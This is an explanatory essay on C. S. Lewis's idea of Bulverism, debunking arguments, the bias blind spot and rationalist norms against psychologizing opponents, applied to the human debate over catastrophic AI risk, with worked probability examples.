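# Bulverism and the norms against psychologizing opponents in the AI risk debate

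## What Lewis meant by Bulverism and how it differs from similar moves

Bulverism is explaining why someone holds a view instead of showing that the view is wrong. The British writer C. S. Lewis coined the word in the 1940s, mainly with Freudians and Marxists in mind, and people now also use it in the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. For example, a sceptic might write, "People who think AI will kill us all grew up on science fiction and lost their religion. Of course they believe in an apocalypse." A worried researcher might write, "The engineers who call the danger hype hold shares in AI companies. They don't want to see it."

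The argument is about whether AI systems that outperform people at most tasks could slip out of human control, with results as bad as human extinction. The concerned side thinks a catastrophe from advanced AI is a serious possibility, and the sceptics doubt it. That question is the object level of the debate, meaning the issue in dispute rather than the people disputing it. Neither invented remark helps answer it, because both could describe their targets accurately without changing how dangerous AI is.

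### The essay

Lewis taught English literature at Oxford and wrote popular defences of Christianity. He published the first version of "Bulverism" as "Notes on the Way" in *Time and Tide*, a political and literary weekly, on 29 March 1941. He then wrote a longer version for the Oxford Socratic Club, where Christians and unbelievers answered one another's papers. The Marion E. Wade Center's *Socratic Club Speakers and Dates* (2018) dates the talk to 7 February 1944. *The Socratic Digest* printed it as "Bulverism" that June (number 2, pages 16 to 20), and Walter Hooper reprinted it after Lewis's death in *God in the Dock* (1970). The last few pages, including the theological ending, are the club secretary's notes on what Lewis said rather than his own prose.

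Lewis begins with people who stop looking at a rose and start thinking about the eye that sees it, until no rose is left. He complains that Freudians and Marxists now do the same with opinions. If a hundred people think Elizabeth I a great queen, the Freudian replies that they all have a mother-complex. If a hundred people think freedom a good thing, the Marxist replies that they belong to a class that profits from free trade. Each reply is a debunking explanation, which traces a belief to a cause in order to show that the belief does not respond to the truth. Lewis's Freudian and Marxist may be composites. Smilde (2008), in *Quotations and Allusions in C. S. Lewis's shorter writings*, gives no source for the Elizabeth example and notes that "ideologically tainted", the phrase Lewis gives his Marxist, was never Marxist terminology.

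Lewis asks the debunkers whether the taint affects all thoughts or only some, and whether it makes a thought false. If it affects all thoughts and makes them false, then Freudianism and Marxism are false too. If a tainted thought can still be true, those theories may be true, but so may everyone else's beliefs. The remaining option is the ordinary view that some thoughts are tainted and others aren't, which requires a way to tell them apart.

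### The bank balance and Ezekiel Bulver

Checking whether a belief agrees with the believer's wishes doesn't show whether the belief is true. Some of the things people want to be true are true, since reality can't go against everyone's wishes in every case. Lewis illustrates this with the example of a bank account.

Suppose a man does his accounts and concludes that he has a large balance. A friend suspects wishful thinking, or what psychologists call motivated reasoning, which is reasoning bent, often unknowingly, towards a conclusion the reasoner wants. The friend could question him for a week about his feelings towards money and still not know what is in the account. To find out, the friend has to check the arithmetic. If it is right, the money is there and any further talk about the man's psychology is a waste of time. If the friend finds a mistake, it is then reasonable to ask what caused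 it, and the man may have wanted the money so badly that he skipped a few debits.

In the language of probability, checking the figures screens off the man's wish, meaning that once you have checked them, learning what he hoped for no longer changes how likely the balance is to be right. Whether his wish tells you anything before you check is a harder question, though Lewis more or less denies that it does. The example is a little too favorable to Lewis, because either party can work out the arithmetic in an afternoon, while there is no comparable set of figures to check for the future of AI.

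Lewis jokingly named the vice after Ezekiel Bulver, its imaginary inventor. At age five, Bulver hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother answer, "Oh you say that because you are a man." He realizes that he can argue without refuting anyone: "Assume that your opponent is wrong, and then explain his error", and everyone will admire you for it. The father's claim is a theorem in Euclid, and it would be true even if his wife were right about his motive and he only talked about geometry to assert himself.

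A person Bulverizes when they assume an opponent is wrong and explain what led the opponent into the error, without ever showing that it is an error. The fault lies entirely in skipping that step, so a remark can be Bulverism even if the explanation is true and the opponent is wrong.

Lewis allows psychological explanations of why someone is wrong, but only after you have shown that they are wrong. *Evading The Issue* (Carson, 1984) keeps this order when restating the essay, and holds that the reasons people believe something become interesting mainly once somebody has shown it to be false. The rationalist community around the website LessWrong, where many arguments about AI risk took shape, has its own version of the rule on Arbital, a site of explanatory articles.

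Lewis adds that any side can use Bulverism. He had heard people dismiss Christianity on the grounds that a comfortable parson had every reason to promise poor workers a reward in the next world. Lewis grants the motive, but says the modern man also has every reason to persuade himself that nothing eternal stands behind the morality he is giving up. Both motives are real enough, and both would exist whether or not Christianity is true. He finds capitalists and Communists dismissing each other's economics in the same way. The two remarks about AI use the shares and the lost religion in this way too.

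### Reasons and causes

In the second half of the essay, Lewis moves from defending particular beliefs against explanations of them to defending reasoning itself, and he separates the reasons for a belief from its ordinary causes. Two men might avoid the same dog, one because a different dog bit him when he was four and the other because he saw this dog bite the postman last week. The childhood bite caused the first man to believe the dog is dangerous but doesn't support that belief, whereas what the second man saw does. Lewis describes a Bulverist as someone who tries to show that the other side has only causes while his own side has only reasons.

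Anyone who extends this to everybody and argues that no human reasoning is sound undermines their own argument, since it is also human reasoning. Lewis is right about this, but his objection only works against someone who debunks all reasoning. A person who says that one particular man is fooling himself about his bank balance does not undermine their own reasoning, so the case against everyday Bulverism has to rest on the bank account example.

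Lewis also built a larger argument on the distinction between reasons and causes. He holds that a belief is worthless if causes alone can account for it. All knowledge depends on axioms and inferences, so if causes produce those, nobody knows anything. The only alternative, he says, is that thought "has reasons only, and no causes". (A few lines earlier he had called a reason a special kind of cause, so presumably he means no ordinary causes.) In the secretary's notes, he then argues for a Reason outside nature, and so for God. Smilde thinks this is perhaps the first public statement of what people later called Lewis's argument from reason, which Lewis set out more fully in his 1947 book *Miracles*.

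A belief can have both causes and reasons, so the weak point is the assumption that causes exclude reasons. When someone enters 7 plus 5, a pocket calculator shows 12, and that answer is correct even if an engineer can trace every current that lit the display. Similarly, suppose the man with the accounts adds up the column three times because he badly wants to be rich. His wish is one of the causes of his belief, and the belief is still well founded.

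The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe brought an objection of this kind to the Socratic Club in February 1948. According to the website Lewisiana, she was criticizing the third chapter of *Miracles*, but the Bulverism essay makes the same assumption. She separated irrational causes of belief, such as wishful thinking, from merely non-rational ones, such as nerve cells firing, which need not undermine reasoning. She argued that a man's thought is rational if he has good reasons and they are genuinely his, whatever else we say about its causes. She was not defending naturalism, the view that nature is all there is. *Distinguishing two theses in Anscombe's reply to C. S. Lewis* (2021) quotes a passage in which she sees no sufficiently good reason to hold the naturalist view of human thought but tells Lewis that he has not refuted it. Lewis partly accepted the criticism, and for the 1960 edition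 of *Miracles* he changed most uses of "irrational" to "non-rational" or a similar term. Some of his defenders reply that the objection misses his argument, because he was asking whether a process wholly determined by causes could be trusted to reach the truth at all.

However that dispute is resolved, Anscombe's objection supports the rule against Bulverism more than it undermines it. If a complete causal history made a belief worthless, a Bulverist could win an argument with a thorough enough biography of his opponent. On Anscombe's view, he would still have to examine his opponent's reasons.

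### Ad hominem and other neighbours

A commenter on Dickieson's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) wondered whether Bulverism was just *ad hominem* under another name. The question is fair, since people use the word loosely. Dickieson, for example, offers the phrases "fake news" and "white male" as signs that we live in a Bulveristic age, but those are mostly labels and contain hardly any explanation.

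Suppose Ruth, an engineer, has calculated that an old bridge can carry lorries. Without checking her calculations, a Bulverist says, "Her grandfather built it. She can't bear to see it closed."

An *ad hominem* attack cites a fault in a person as grounds for rejecting their claim, as in "Ruth cheats at cards, so don't believe her figure for the bridge." This accusation doesn't explain how she got her figure. Lewis's rule, taken literally, covers explanations of error, so it doesn't apply to a plain insult. The insult still fails his test, because nobody has checked Ruth's calculation. Some logicians also count remarks about a speaker's interests and circumstances as *ad hominem*, and under that broader definition Bulverism is one type of *ad hominem*.

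The genetic fallacy is the inference that a claim is false (or true) because of where it came from. An example is arguing that the bridge will fall because Ruth found her method in an astrology magazine. Unlike Bulverism, the genetic fallacy need not involve anyone's motives, since the origin can be a magazine, a dream or a government office. It also uses the origin as a premise for concluding that the claim is false, whereas a Bulverist assumes from the start that Ruth is wrong. In conversation the two can be hard to tell apart, because a listener may take "her grandfather built it" as an argument that the bridge is unsafe. Lewis's rule also forbids the inference whenever it replaces checking the calculations.

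In an appeal to motive, the speaker openly argues that a claim is false because of the motive behind it, for example that Ruth's figure is wrong because a haulage firm pays her. This clearly breaks Lewis's rule that you must show someone is wrong before explaining why. In his bank balance example, a friend would make the same mistake by concluding that the account is empty because the man wants it to be full.

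Now suppose an inspector reworks the calculations, finds that Ruth entered half the weight of a lorry, and adds that she probably wanted the bridge open too much to notice. This is psychologizing, which means explaining an opponent's belief by their mind, motives or background, whether or not anyone has argued against the belief first. Lewis allows the remark because the inspector has already argued against the belief. The remark may still be false, since people also make such mistakes by accident, and it adds nothing to the refutation. The inspector can point to the wrong number, but in a dispute without agreed arithmetic, each side is apt to think that it refuted the other long ago and is therefore free to psychologize.

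Taking the outside view means judging a claim by the kind of claim it is and the kind of people who make it, without examining its content. Suppose engineers passed fifty old bridges as safe, and twelve later had to close. A council might then put the chance that Ruth is wrong at about a quarter before anyone reads her report. Lewis's rule about order doesn't forbid this, because the council has neither assumed an error nor explained one. His more absolute claim, that working through the sum is your only chance of finding out, seems to forbid it. Taken literally, that claim is too strong, since insurers stay in business by estimating risk from group statistics. But the figure of a quarter describes bridges in general, and a council that had Ruth's report and relied on that figure alone would be lazy.

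The last similar move is discounting the word of a witness who has a stake in the matter. Suppose Ruth also reports that she climbed down and found the bolts sound. Concrete now covers the bolts, and she earns a bonus if the bridge opens. We have only her word this time, and how much to trust it depends on her honesty, her eyesight and her stake in the bridge opening. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, points out that we get most of our beliefs from what others tell us, and that we often reject what they tell us by attributing a bias to them. Lewis's rule doesn't forbid discounting Ruth's report, as long as we conclude only that we don't know enough about the bolts to say whether they are sound. Concluding that they are rotten would be appealing to motive again. The discount also applies only to what Ruth says she saw, because her calculation is on paper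 and needs the same checking whether or not she earns a bonus.

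## Whether the cause of a belief is evidence about its truth

Ruth's bonus made her word about the bolts weaker evidence, but it didn't loosen any bolts. A debunking argument takes this kind of doubt as far as it will go:

1. A person believes a claim because of some cause.
2. That cause would have produced the belief whether or not the claim was true.
3. So the person's belief is no evidence for the claim.

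When the argument is applied to an engineer who owns shares in an AI company, its premises are that he thinks AI is safe because he owns the shares, and that he would think so even if AI were dangerous. If both are true, his opinion gives nobody else a reason to think AI is safe. People who argue this way often want to go further and conclude that AI is dangerous, but that doesn't follow, just as a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is no evidence about whether the room is at 20 degrees.

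The philosopher Kahane draws the same limit in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), which discusses attempts to undermine moral beliefs by pointing to their origins in evolution. He says such an argument can show that someone isn't justified in believing a claim, but can't show on its own that the claim is false. He adds that both sides of a dispute may be open to debunking. If shares fully explain the engineer's calm and science fiction fully explains the researcher's alarm, then neither opinion is evidence about AI.

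### The arithmetic of a biased witness

Suppose there is an even chance, before Lewis's man with the bank account speaks, that he has a large balance. Of 200 such men, 100 would have a large balance and 100 would not.

Suppose 100 of 200 men have a large balance. If the men are good judges of their own money, perhaps 90 of the 100 who have a large balance will say so, and only 10 of the other 100 will claim to have one. Of the 100 men who make the claim, 90 are right, so a man's claim raises the probability that he has a large balance from 50% to 90%. Now suppose wishful thinking leads 90 men in each group to make the claim. Then 90 of 180 are right, and the probability stays at 50%. It doesn't fall below 50%, however strong the wish. With a milder bias, 90 of the men with a large balance and 60 of the men without one make the claim, so 90 of 150 are right and the probability is 60%.

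If a friend trusted the man at first and later learned about his wishful thinking, the friend's confidence in the claimed balance would drop from 90% to 50%. The friend would only be taking back the support that the man's word had seemed to give. But the drop can feel like finding evidence against the claim, which is probably why people mistake debunking for refutation.

The man's claim to have a large balance is evidence against it only if he is more likely to make the claim when he doesn't have the money than when he does. Take 100 rich men and 100 broke men. If the rich tend to keep quiet about money and only 30 of them claim a large balance, while 90 of the broke men do, then 30 of the 120 who make the claim are telling the truth, and the probability falls from 50% to 25%. Anyone who uses a motive as evidence against a claim has to show that this pattern exists. A wish to be rich isn't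 enough, because men with money have it too.

So Lewis was right that we can't learn the man's bank balance by asking about his feelings, though we could learn how far to trust his word.

### Whether the cause did all the work

White (2010) opens *You just believe that because* with a man who believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. The memory both causes and justifies the belief. Saying "You only believe that because..." is damaging only if the cause given has no connection to the truth.

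Kahane calls a process of that kind "off track". Deciding what to believe by flipping a coin is off track, and so is the reasoning of a doting mother who would admire whatever her son did. But he thinks an off-track cause undermines a belief only if it explains the belief so completely that it leaves no role for anything that responds to the truth. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity, but this doesn't weaken the theory or his grounds for believing it.

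His main example is a speculation about Karl Marx, who may have had a painful skin disease that supposedly causes self-loathing. Some people have suggested that Marx's theory of alienation came from the disease. Even if that is right, the disease may only have drawn his attention to something he had independent reason to believe. Or it may have produced the belief at first, and then Marx went looking for good reasons and found them, and those reasons kept the belief going. (The search can also go badly. If the same off-track cause shaped his view of which reasons were good, he was only rationalizing.)

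The remark about science fiction has the same gap. A researcher might have become interested in AI at fourteen because of a novel and then spent twenty years studying it. A critic who brings up the novel needs to show that it still explains the researcher's worry, so that the researcher would be just as worried if those twenty years had turned up nothing worrying. That is an ambitious claim about someone's psychology, and it needs its own evidence. Kahane complains that scholars in parts of the humanities and social sciences often make a surprising guess about where a view came from, treat the guess as established without such evidence, and then treat the view as discredited.

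Kahane answers the obvious objection, that we should just look at Marx's reasons, by distinguishing whether Marx was justified from whether someone could justify the theory. He also thinks that debunking matters most where people have no further reasons to give and can only appeal to intuition, since discrediting the intuition may leave nothing else to examine. He has ethics in mind, but forecasts about AI also rest partly on hunches, which debunking damages more than it damages calculations. One such hunch is about whether a very capable system would tend to seek power.

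### Doubting your own beliefs

The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements true by meaning alone ("bachelors are unmarried") from statements that depend on how the world is. Harvard students tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction and was disturbed to think that he did so because he had gone to Oxford.

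*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) uses Cohen to pose a puzzle. Something irrelevant has influenced nearly everything we believe. If such influence always undermined a belief, we could hardly believe anything, yet sometimes it plainly matters. Vavova imagines an experiment in which you watch a video, read some data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients, and go home convinced that it works. The experimenters then write to say that they put subliminal cues in half of the videos, and that everyone who saw the cues came to believe what the cues suggested, but they won't tell you whether your video had them.

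Your belief is still some evidence that pet therapy works, though it would be silly to argue that you must have been lucky with your video because the therapy does work and you believe it does. Suppose the odds that it works were even to begin with, and that people who saw no cues become convinced 90% of the time if it works and 10% of the time if it doesn't. People who saw the cues become convinced regardless. Since you don't know which group you were in, you were 95% likely to become convinced if the therapy works and 55% likely if it doesn't, so the probability that it works is 63%. Without the letter, it would have been 90%.

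Vavova's rule is that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken, where "independent" means that you set aside the belief and the arguments for it. She contrasts this with a stricter rule that you must revise unless you have independent reason to think you are *not* mistaken. White distrusts demands of this kind because they lead to general scepticism. Nobody can show, without relying on anything in doubt, that they aren't a brain in a vat. Vavova agrees about the stricter rule but thinks hers avoids the problem, because it doesn't require you to revise a belief just because you could be wrong. It does require revision after the letter from the experimenters, which makes error likely.

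White also suspects that these worries are really about disagreement, and that Cohen should be bothered by the clever people at Harvard who disagree with him. Vavova answers that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but we would still have reason to worry. Her answer seems right, although in arguments about AI, worries about a belief's cause and worries about disagreement usually arise together.

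A student joins an AI safety group and comes out worried. She knows that she would have come out relaxed if she had joined a different laboratory across town. If she has no independent reason to think that the safety group is the better judge, she should become less confident that AI is dangerous. She can't defend the group by saying that the danger is real, because that is the belief in question, but she could point to the group's record of successful predictions, if it has one. A relaxed student at the other laboratory is in the same position. Vavova's rule doesn't determine how much confidence either student should lose. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, also discusses "gray cases", in which an irrelevant factor gives someone cause to worry about a belief but doesn't justify giving it up.

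### When you can read the argument

So far the only evidence has been that somebody believes something, but people in the AI debate also publish their arguments, and an argument can make facts about its author irrelevant. The usual rationalist statement of this is *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and one of the best-known people on the concerned side. The essay compares Barry, a famous geologist, with Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent. When each makes a surprising claim about rocks, a listener sensibly gives Barry's claim a 90% probability and Charles's 10%. But if both then present full technical cases that are equally good, the references check out, and the listener can follow the cases, Barry has at best a minor advantage.

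Yudkowsky explains the probability with a sprinkler. When it is running, the sidewalk is slippery 90% of the time. It runs for 10% of the night, so if all you know is that it's night, the probability that the sidewalk is slippery is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the probability is 90%, and learning that it's also night changes nothing:

P(slippery | night, sprinkler) = P(slippery | sprinkler)

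The sprinkler screens off the night, because night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler. In the same way, a true claim tends to have good arguments in its favour, and those arguments persuade experts. An expert's opinion is a sign that good arguments exist, and once you have the arguments themselves you no longer need the sign:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

This formula can also apply to a motive instead of an expert. For example, once the friend has checked every figure, it applies to the man's wish to be rich.

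Yudkowsky acknowledges that this never works perfectly. A good authority is more likely to know about counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and some steps rest on intuitions that take thirty years to acquire. He would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself, though when he once found a mistake in one of Jaynes's books, he went by the algebra. An early commenter objected that full technical cases are rare, and that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people still defer too much to authority when they could partly check an argument for themselves.

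When a check catches only some errors, it still makes sense to put less trust in a sum that passes if its author's motives make him more prone to error. Suppose your way of checking sums passes every correct one but misses 30% of the errors. A careful author gets 10% of his sums wrong. Out of 1,000 sums, 900 are right and pass, and 30 of the 100 wrong ones also pass, so a sum that passes has a 97% chance of being right. A second author wants certain answers so badly that he gets half his sums wrong. Out of his 1,000 sums, 500 right ones and 150 wrong ones pass, so a sum that passes has only a 77% chance of being right.

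If the check caught every error, both figures would be 100% and you could ignore who the author was. If it missed 90% of errors, the figures would be 91% and 53%, and most of what you knew would come from knowing the author.

Forecasts about future AI are closer to the last case. An argument that AI will escape human control, or that it won't, depends on how systems that nobody has built will behave, and on words like "intelligence" and "power" whose meaning can shift from one step to the next. A reader can find nothing wrong with it and still have learned fairly little about whether it is right. So the author's motives are still some evidence, on both sides. But checking the argument again usually helps more than studying the author. If each checker misses 30% of errors and three independently pass the biased author's sum, the probability that it is right rises from 77% after one check to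 about 97%, the same as for the careful author's sum after one check. It is hard, though, to find checkers who don't all miss the same errors.

### Which arguments get made

Suppose the man brings his friend a shoebox of bank slips to prove that he is rich. The friend examines every slip and finds them all genuine. But the man enjoys looking at deposits, so he kept those slips and threw away most of the withdrawal slips. The friend cannot discover this by examining the slips in the box, however carefully he does it.

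Something similar may affect the arguments about AI risk, which is one reason to be uneasy about very high estimates of the danger. A small, able group spent years working out why advanced AI might be catastrophic. Most people who read their case and found it absurd went back to neuroscience or engineering rather than spend years writing a reply. Their quick objections were often weak, and the concerned side had answers ready, but the objections might have been much better with the same years of work. Suppose each side has ten good arguments available, and people have found nine for one side and three for the other. A fair-minded reader who hears all twelve and judges each correctly will still think that one side is far ahead.

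This can happen even when everyone is honest and judges arguments without bias, because it only requires people to work on what they find convincing. The problem is missing arguments, and screening off doesn't help with those because it only lets you ignore who made an argument you have in front of you.

The same suspicion applies to every theory that began with a few enthusiasts, including the ones that turned out to be true. It can also mislead people about established science, since defenders of evolution built up large collections of answers to creationists and were right. Because of selection, the fact that one side seems to win whenever people argue is weaker evidence that it is right, but the individual arguments are as good as they were. The imbalance can also reverse, since AI companies have the money to pay for the case that their products are safe. A better test might be whether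 people tend to move towards one side as they learn more, provided that people who aren't sympathetic to that side also keep learning.

### Company leaders and their forecasts

Predicting rapid AI progress helps the heads of AI companies attract customers and investors, so many people dismiss their predictions as hype. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders mostly overestimated it, but only slightly.

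Someone who ignored the leaders because of their motives and listened to the superforecasters would have ended up further from the truth. One likely reason is that a company leader's job gives them both an interest in the answer and an early look at unreleased models.

The leaders did err in the direction of their interest. Todd says you would have done pretty well by assuming that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months, or up to three times as long. Stricter scoring can make them look much worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) picks out the loudest public predictions. By August it had settled five of them and marked four as missed. Three of the misses were by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, all about what AI would do by or in 2025. But five forecasts chosen for loudness are a poor sample, and a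 prediction that comes true a few months late still counts as a miss.

Todd's result also can't show that the leaders' optimism responded to the evidence. Progress was very fast during those 18 months, so leaders who always predict fast progress would have looked right too. But the result does count against inferring that a claim is false because the people making it profit from doing so.

These scores cover forecasts of AI progress, not of catastrophe, and skill at one may not carry over to the other. The chance of a catastrophe depends partly on how governments and companies respond, and Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, observes that people with a strong record on AI capabilities have done worse at forecasting politics, the economy and culture.

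## Rationalist rules against guessing at motives, and the case against them

An opponent's motives are sometimes weak evidence, so a community that argues a lot has to decide when its members may bring them up. Arbital's *Psychologizing*, which a LessWrong commenter attributes to Yudkowsky, allows writers on the site to psychologize, because cognitive biases are real and sometimes explain mistakes, but requires them to label it every time. They may never Bulverize, which on Arbital means discussing at length why somebody is biased or thinking poorly before arguing on the object level that they are mistaken.

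A writer who wants to speculate about why people believe in UFOs should first link to a page arguing that there are none, say that she thinks it settles the matter, and ask readers who don't know the arguments to read it before continuing. Then she can write, "Given that I think there are in fact no UFOs, I will now psychologize". A reader who finds the page unconvincing knows that the speculation depends on it, and anyone who wants to object knows what to attack.

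The rule doesn't ensure that the linked page is any good. A sceptic about AI risk could link to a weak essay on why AI will stay under control and then write several pages about science fiction, all properly labelled. But readers could at least check the essay, whereas they have no argument to check when a writer treats the question as settled long ago.

Arbital's label makes writing duller by design. Psychologizing is fun, and it could take over a site that did nothing to discourage it. It is also easy, since you can explain why people believe in UFOs without learning anything about radar. The clumsy label makes psychologizing somewhat less fun and less persuasive but removes no information, so writers can still make their points.

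### When a charge of bias is worth making

One LessWrong commenter distrusted the Arbital page because it called psychologizing dangerous without elaborating. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and rationalist blogger, gives fuller reasons in his Slate Star Codex post *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019).

He complains that biases are too easy to find. A liberal can assume he leans conservative because he is a well-off straight white man, and a conservative can assume the opposite because he is a college-educated atheist Jewish psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. Someone who can't think of a real bias can invent one. He offers "hidebound Luddite-ism" to explain why people oppose moon colonies, then wonders whether it exists. Biases about human extinction are just as easy to find. *Comparative Bias*, a post on a forum about how to do the most good, has one column of biases that could make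 a LessWrong member worry about extinction and another of biases that could make the same person dismiss it. Its author wishes people would compare the sizes of these biases.

People are also quicker to object to biases that hurt their own side. Alexander cites an experiment in which pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian viewers watched a video about the conflict that was meant to be neutral, and each group thought it favoured the other side. *When do we care about political neutrality* reports that partisans who noticed a bias in favour of their own side in news items were no keener to correct it than partisans who noticed no bias.

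Even when a bias is real, it may not be clear which way to adjust for it. In a debate about cutting teachers' pay, a teacher has more at stake than a plumber but also knows more about teaching. Alexander imagines King Edward debating a Jew about whether to expel the Jews from England. It would be monstrous to discount the Jew's opinion because he has more to lose. One commenter replied that the danger of cigarettes, another of Alexander's cases, is a question of fact, so it doesn't matter who would be harmed by the answer. That is true, but a tobacco executive with a stake in the answer may also have read the company's research, and the heads of AI companies are in the same position.

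Finally, Alexander argues that a charge of bias gives the accused no useful way to respond. When someone asks whether he holds an opinion only because he grew up in a liberal Jewish milieu, he examines the opinion and finds that it still seems right. He could drop it anyway, keep it and feel guilty, or reply that the other person grew up among conservative Gentiles. He thinks anyone with some self-awareness has probably allowed for such biases already.

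Alexander still thinks it fair to bring up a bias if it will surprise the listener, if you can measure it, or if you can point to a less biased source. He also exempts private conversations between people who trust each other. Suppose a researcher reports that an AI company's new model is safe, and a critic discovers that the researcher owns $200,000 of the company's shares and never disclosed them. Readers didn't know this, and they can look for an evaluator who owns no shares. The dollar figure measures the researcher's stake, though not his bias. If the critic instead writes, "You are a technophile," the researcher presumably knows that already. Nobody can say how much his technophilia affected the report, and it is hard to find an evaluator with no feelings about technology. The undisclosed shares are a good reason to want a second report, as is an undisclosed contract with a campaign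 for stricter AI laws if the report says the model is dangerous.

Most of all, Alexander wants people to look for their own biases. He suspects he is biased against communism because many communists he met were nasty to him, so he reads communist books and looks for good communist arguments. He knows his own history better than a stranger does and is less likely to invent charges against himself.

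### Biases as ammunition

Yudkowsky warned in *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007) that learning about biases can make people worse at reasoning. He once told his mother that experts who say they are 99% confident are right only about 70% of the time, and hastily added that she should apply this to herself too. She replied, "Are you kidding? This is great! I'm going to use it all the time!"

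Another man learned about overconfidence, stopped trusting experts, and then made an elaborate and shaky forecast of his own. Yudkowsky told him how clever people argue away whatever they don't like. The next time Yudkowsky said something unwelcome, the man accused him of being a sophisticated arguer without pointing to a flaw in his argument. Yudkowsky calls this a "Fully General Counterargument" because it works equally well against every argument. He also cites the political scientists Taber and Lodge, who found that politically knowledgeable people were more prone to biased reasoning and attributed this to their having more ammunition against unwelcome facts. Rationalists know long lists of biases, which gives them more ammunition than most people.

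When LessWrong reran the essay, a commenter admitted they could think of several plausible biases to pin on any opponent. The accusations would probably sway onlookers even if they were false, and the commenter found it hard to imagine doing the same with mathematics. In another discussion, a LessWrong commenter argued that letting psychological evidence into a debate favours whoever is more charismatic, or better at pointing out biases, over whoever is right. The same person had once taken a friend aside during a heated group conversation to ask whether the friend was rationalizing. The question could be a kindness in private, but asking it in front of the group could have been a way to win the argument.

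### How people judge bias in others

Alexander's suggestion that self-aware people have already allowed for their biases doesn't fit the experiments very well. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases and asked how strongly they and the average American showed each one, on a scale from 1 to 9. The average ratings were 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American. In the next year's class, 30 students also rated themselves below their average classmate, 5.05 to 5.85. Stanford students may be less biased than most Americans, which could explain the first result but not the second, because a class can't be less biased than its own average.

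The same researchers then gave 20 pairs of students a fake test of social intelligence. They told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that he or she had scored high, and told the other that he or she had scored low. In 15 of the pairs, the student with the high score thought the test more valid than the student with the low score did. The researchers explained this bias to the students and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test. Students in those 15 pairs rated the influence at 4.30 for their partners and 3.57 for themselves.

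These were small samples, but *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) repeated the surveys with 969 people and found the same gap. In the largest group, 621 Americans rated their own bias at 4.69 and other people's at 6.48. A group of 45 Hong Kong students who had already studied biases still rated themselves as less biased than their fellow students. Intelligence doesn't seem to reduce the gap either. *Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) found that the two were unrelated, and that people with a larger gap were more likely to ignore advice.

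Pronin (2006), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, explains the gap partly by how people check for bias. They judge others by what they do, but judge themselves by introspection, which usually doesn't reveal bias. Alexander's communist books are a better way to find one's own biases because they bring in something from outside. Pronin also describes experiments in which people overestimated how much self-interest moves others. Students' plans to donate blood didn't depend on whether they would be paid, but they assumed that other students' plans would. Someone who sees that an engineer owns shares in an AI company may likewise overestimate how much the shares influence the engineer.

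Disagreement makes people see more bias. In *When disagreement gets ugly* (2008), Kennedy and Pronin describe experiments on how this can turn a disagreement into a fight. Students read a mock interview with a college president about affirmative action, and the more they disagreed with her, the more biased they thought she was, according to Princeton University's *Taking a deeper look at how people relate to each other* (2009). Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases* reports that the extremity of her position made no significant difference. In another experiment, participants said how they would deal with a senator who opposed them on an issue they cared about. Nearly all preferred cooperation, but those who had read a profile describing the senator as prone to bias preferred it less strongly and were more willing to attack the senator's credibility. People also judged an opponent who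 used such tactics to be more biased, and felt more inclined to retaliate.

Kennedy and Pronin call this a "bias-perception conflict spiral". These experiments tested its steps separately, using people the participants had only read about, so they are weaker evidence about how long a real quarrel keeps escalating. But they suggest you should distrust the feeling that your opponent is biased, because you would probably have it about almost anyone who disagreed with you as strongly. It may also be possible to slow the spiral. Lees and Cikara (2020), in *Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts*, found that people overestimate how negatively their side's behaviour is seen by the other side, and that telling them this made them less inclined to think badly of the other side's motives.

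### The case for naming motives

The same research can support the opposite conclusion. If people can't see their own biases, somebody else has to point them out, and a rule that discourages this will leave many biases uncorrected.

In *Assume Bad Faith*, Zack M. Davis (2023) thinks hidden motives are everywhere. He defines bad faith as having real reasons that differ from your apparent ones. A soldier who waves a white flag and then shoots is acting in bad faith, but a soldier in uniform who openly shoots at you is not. Davis argues that evolution shaped people to believe what it benefited their ancestors to believe, and that the most persuasive lie is one you believe yourself. So he finds it odd that people treat an accusation of bad faith as grounds for exile.

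Davis's main evidence is that honest disagreements end quickly. If you think a concert is on Thursday and your friend has just seen on the website that it is on Friday, you change your mind at once. If two equally good students get different answers to a physics problem, each immediately becomes less confident. Most disputes that people care about don't go like this, so Davis infers that something besides a wish for the right answer keeps them going.

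This inference is weak for disputes about AI. People can't check the answer on a website, and they start from different hunches about what very capable systems will do, so two honest people could read the same arguments and disagree for years. One reader of Davis's essay made the general point that many disagreements come from different starting assumptions. Another said that technical discussions of software engineering can get heated too.

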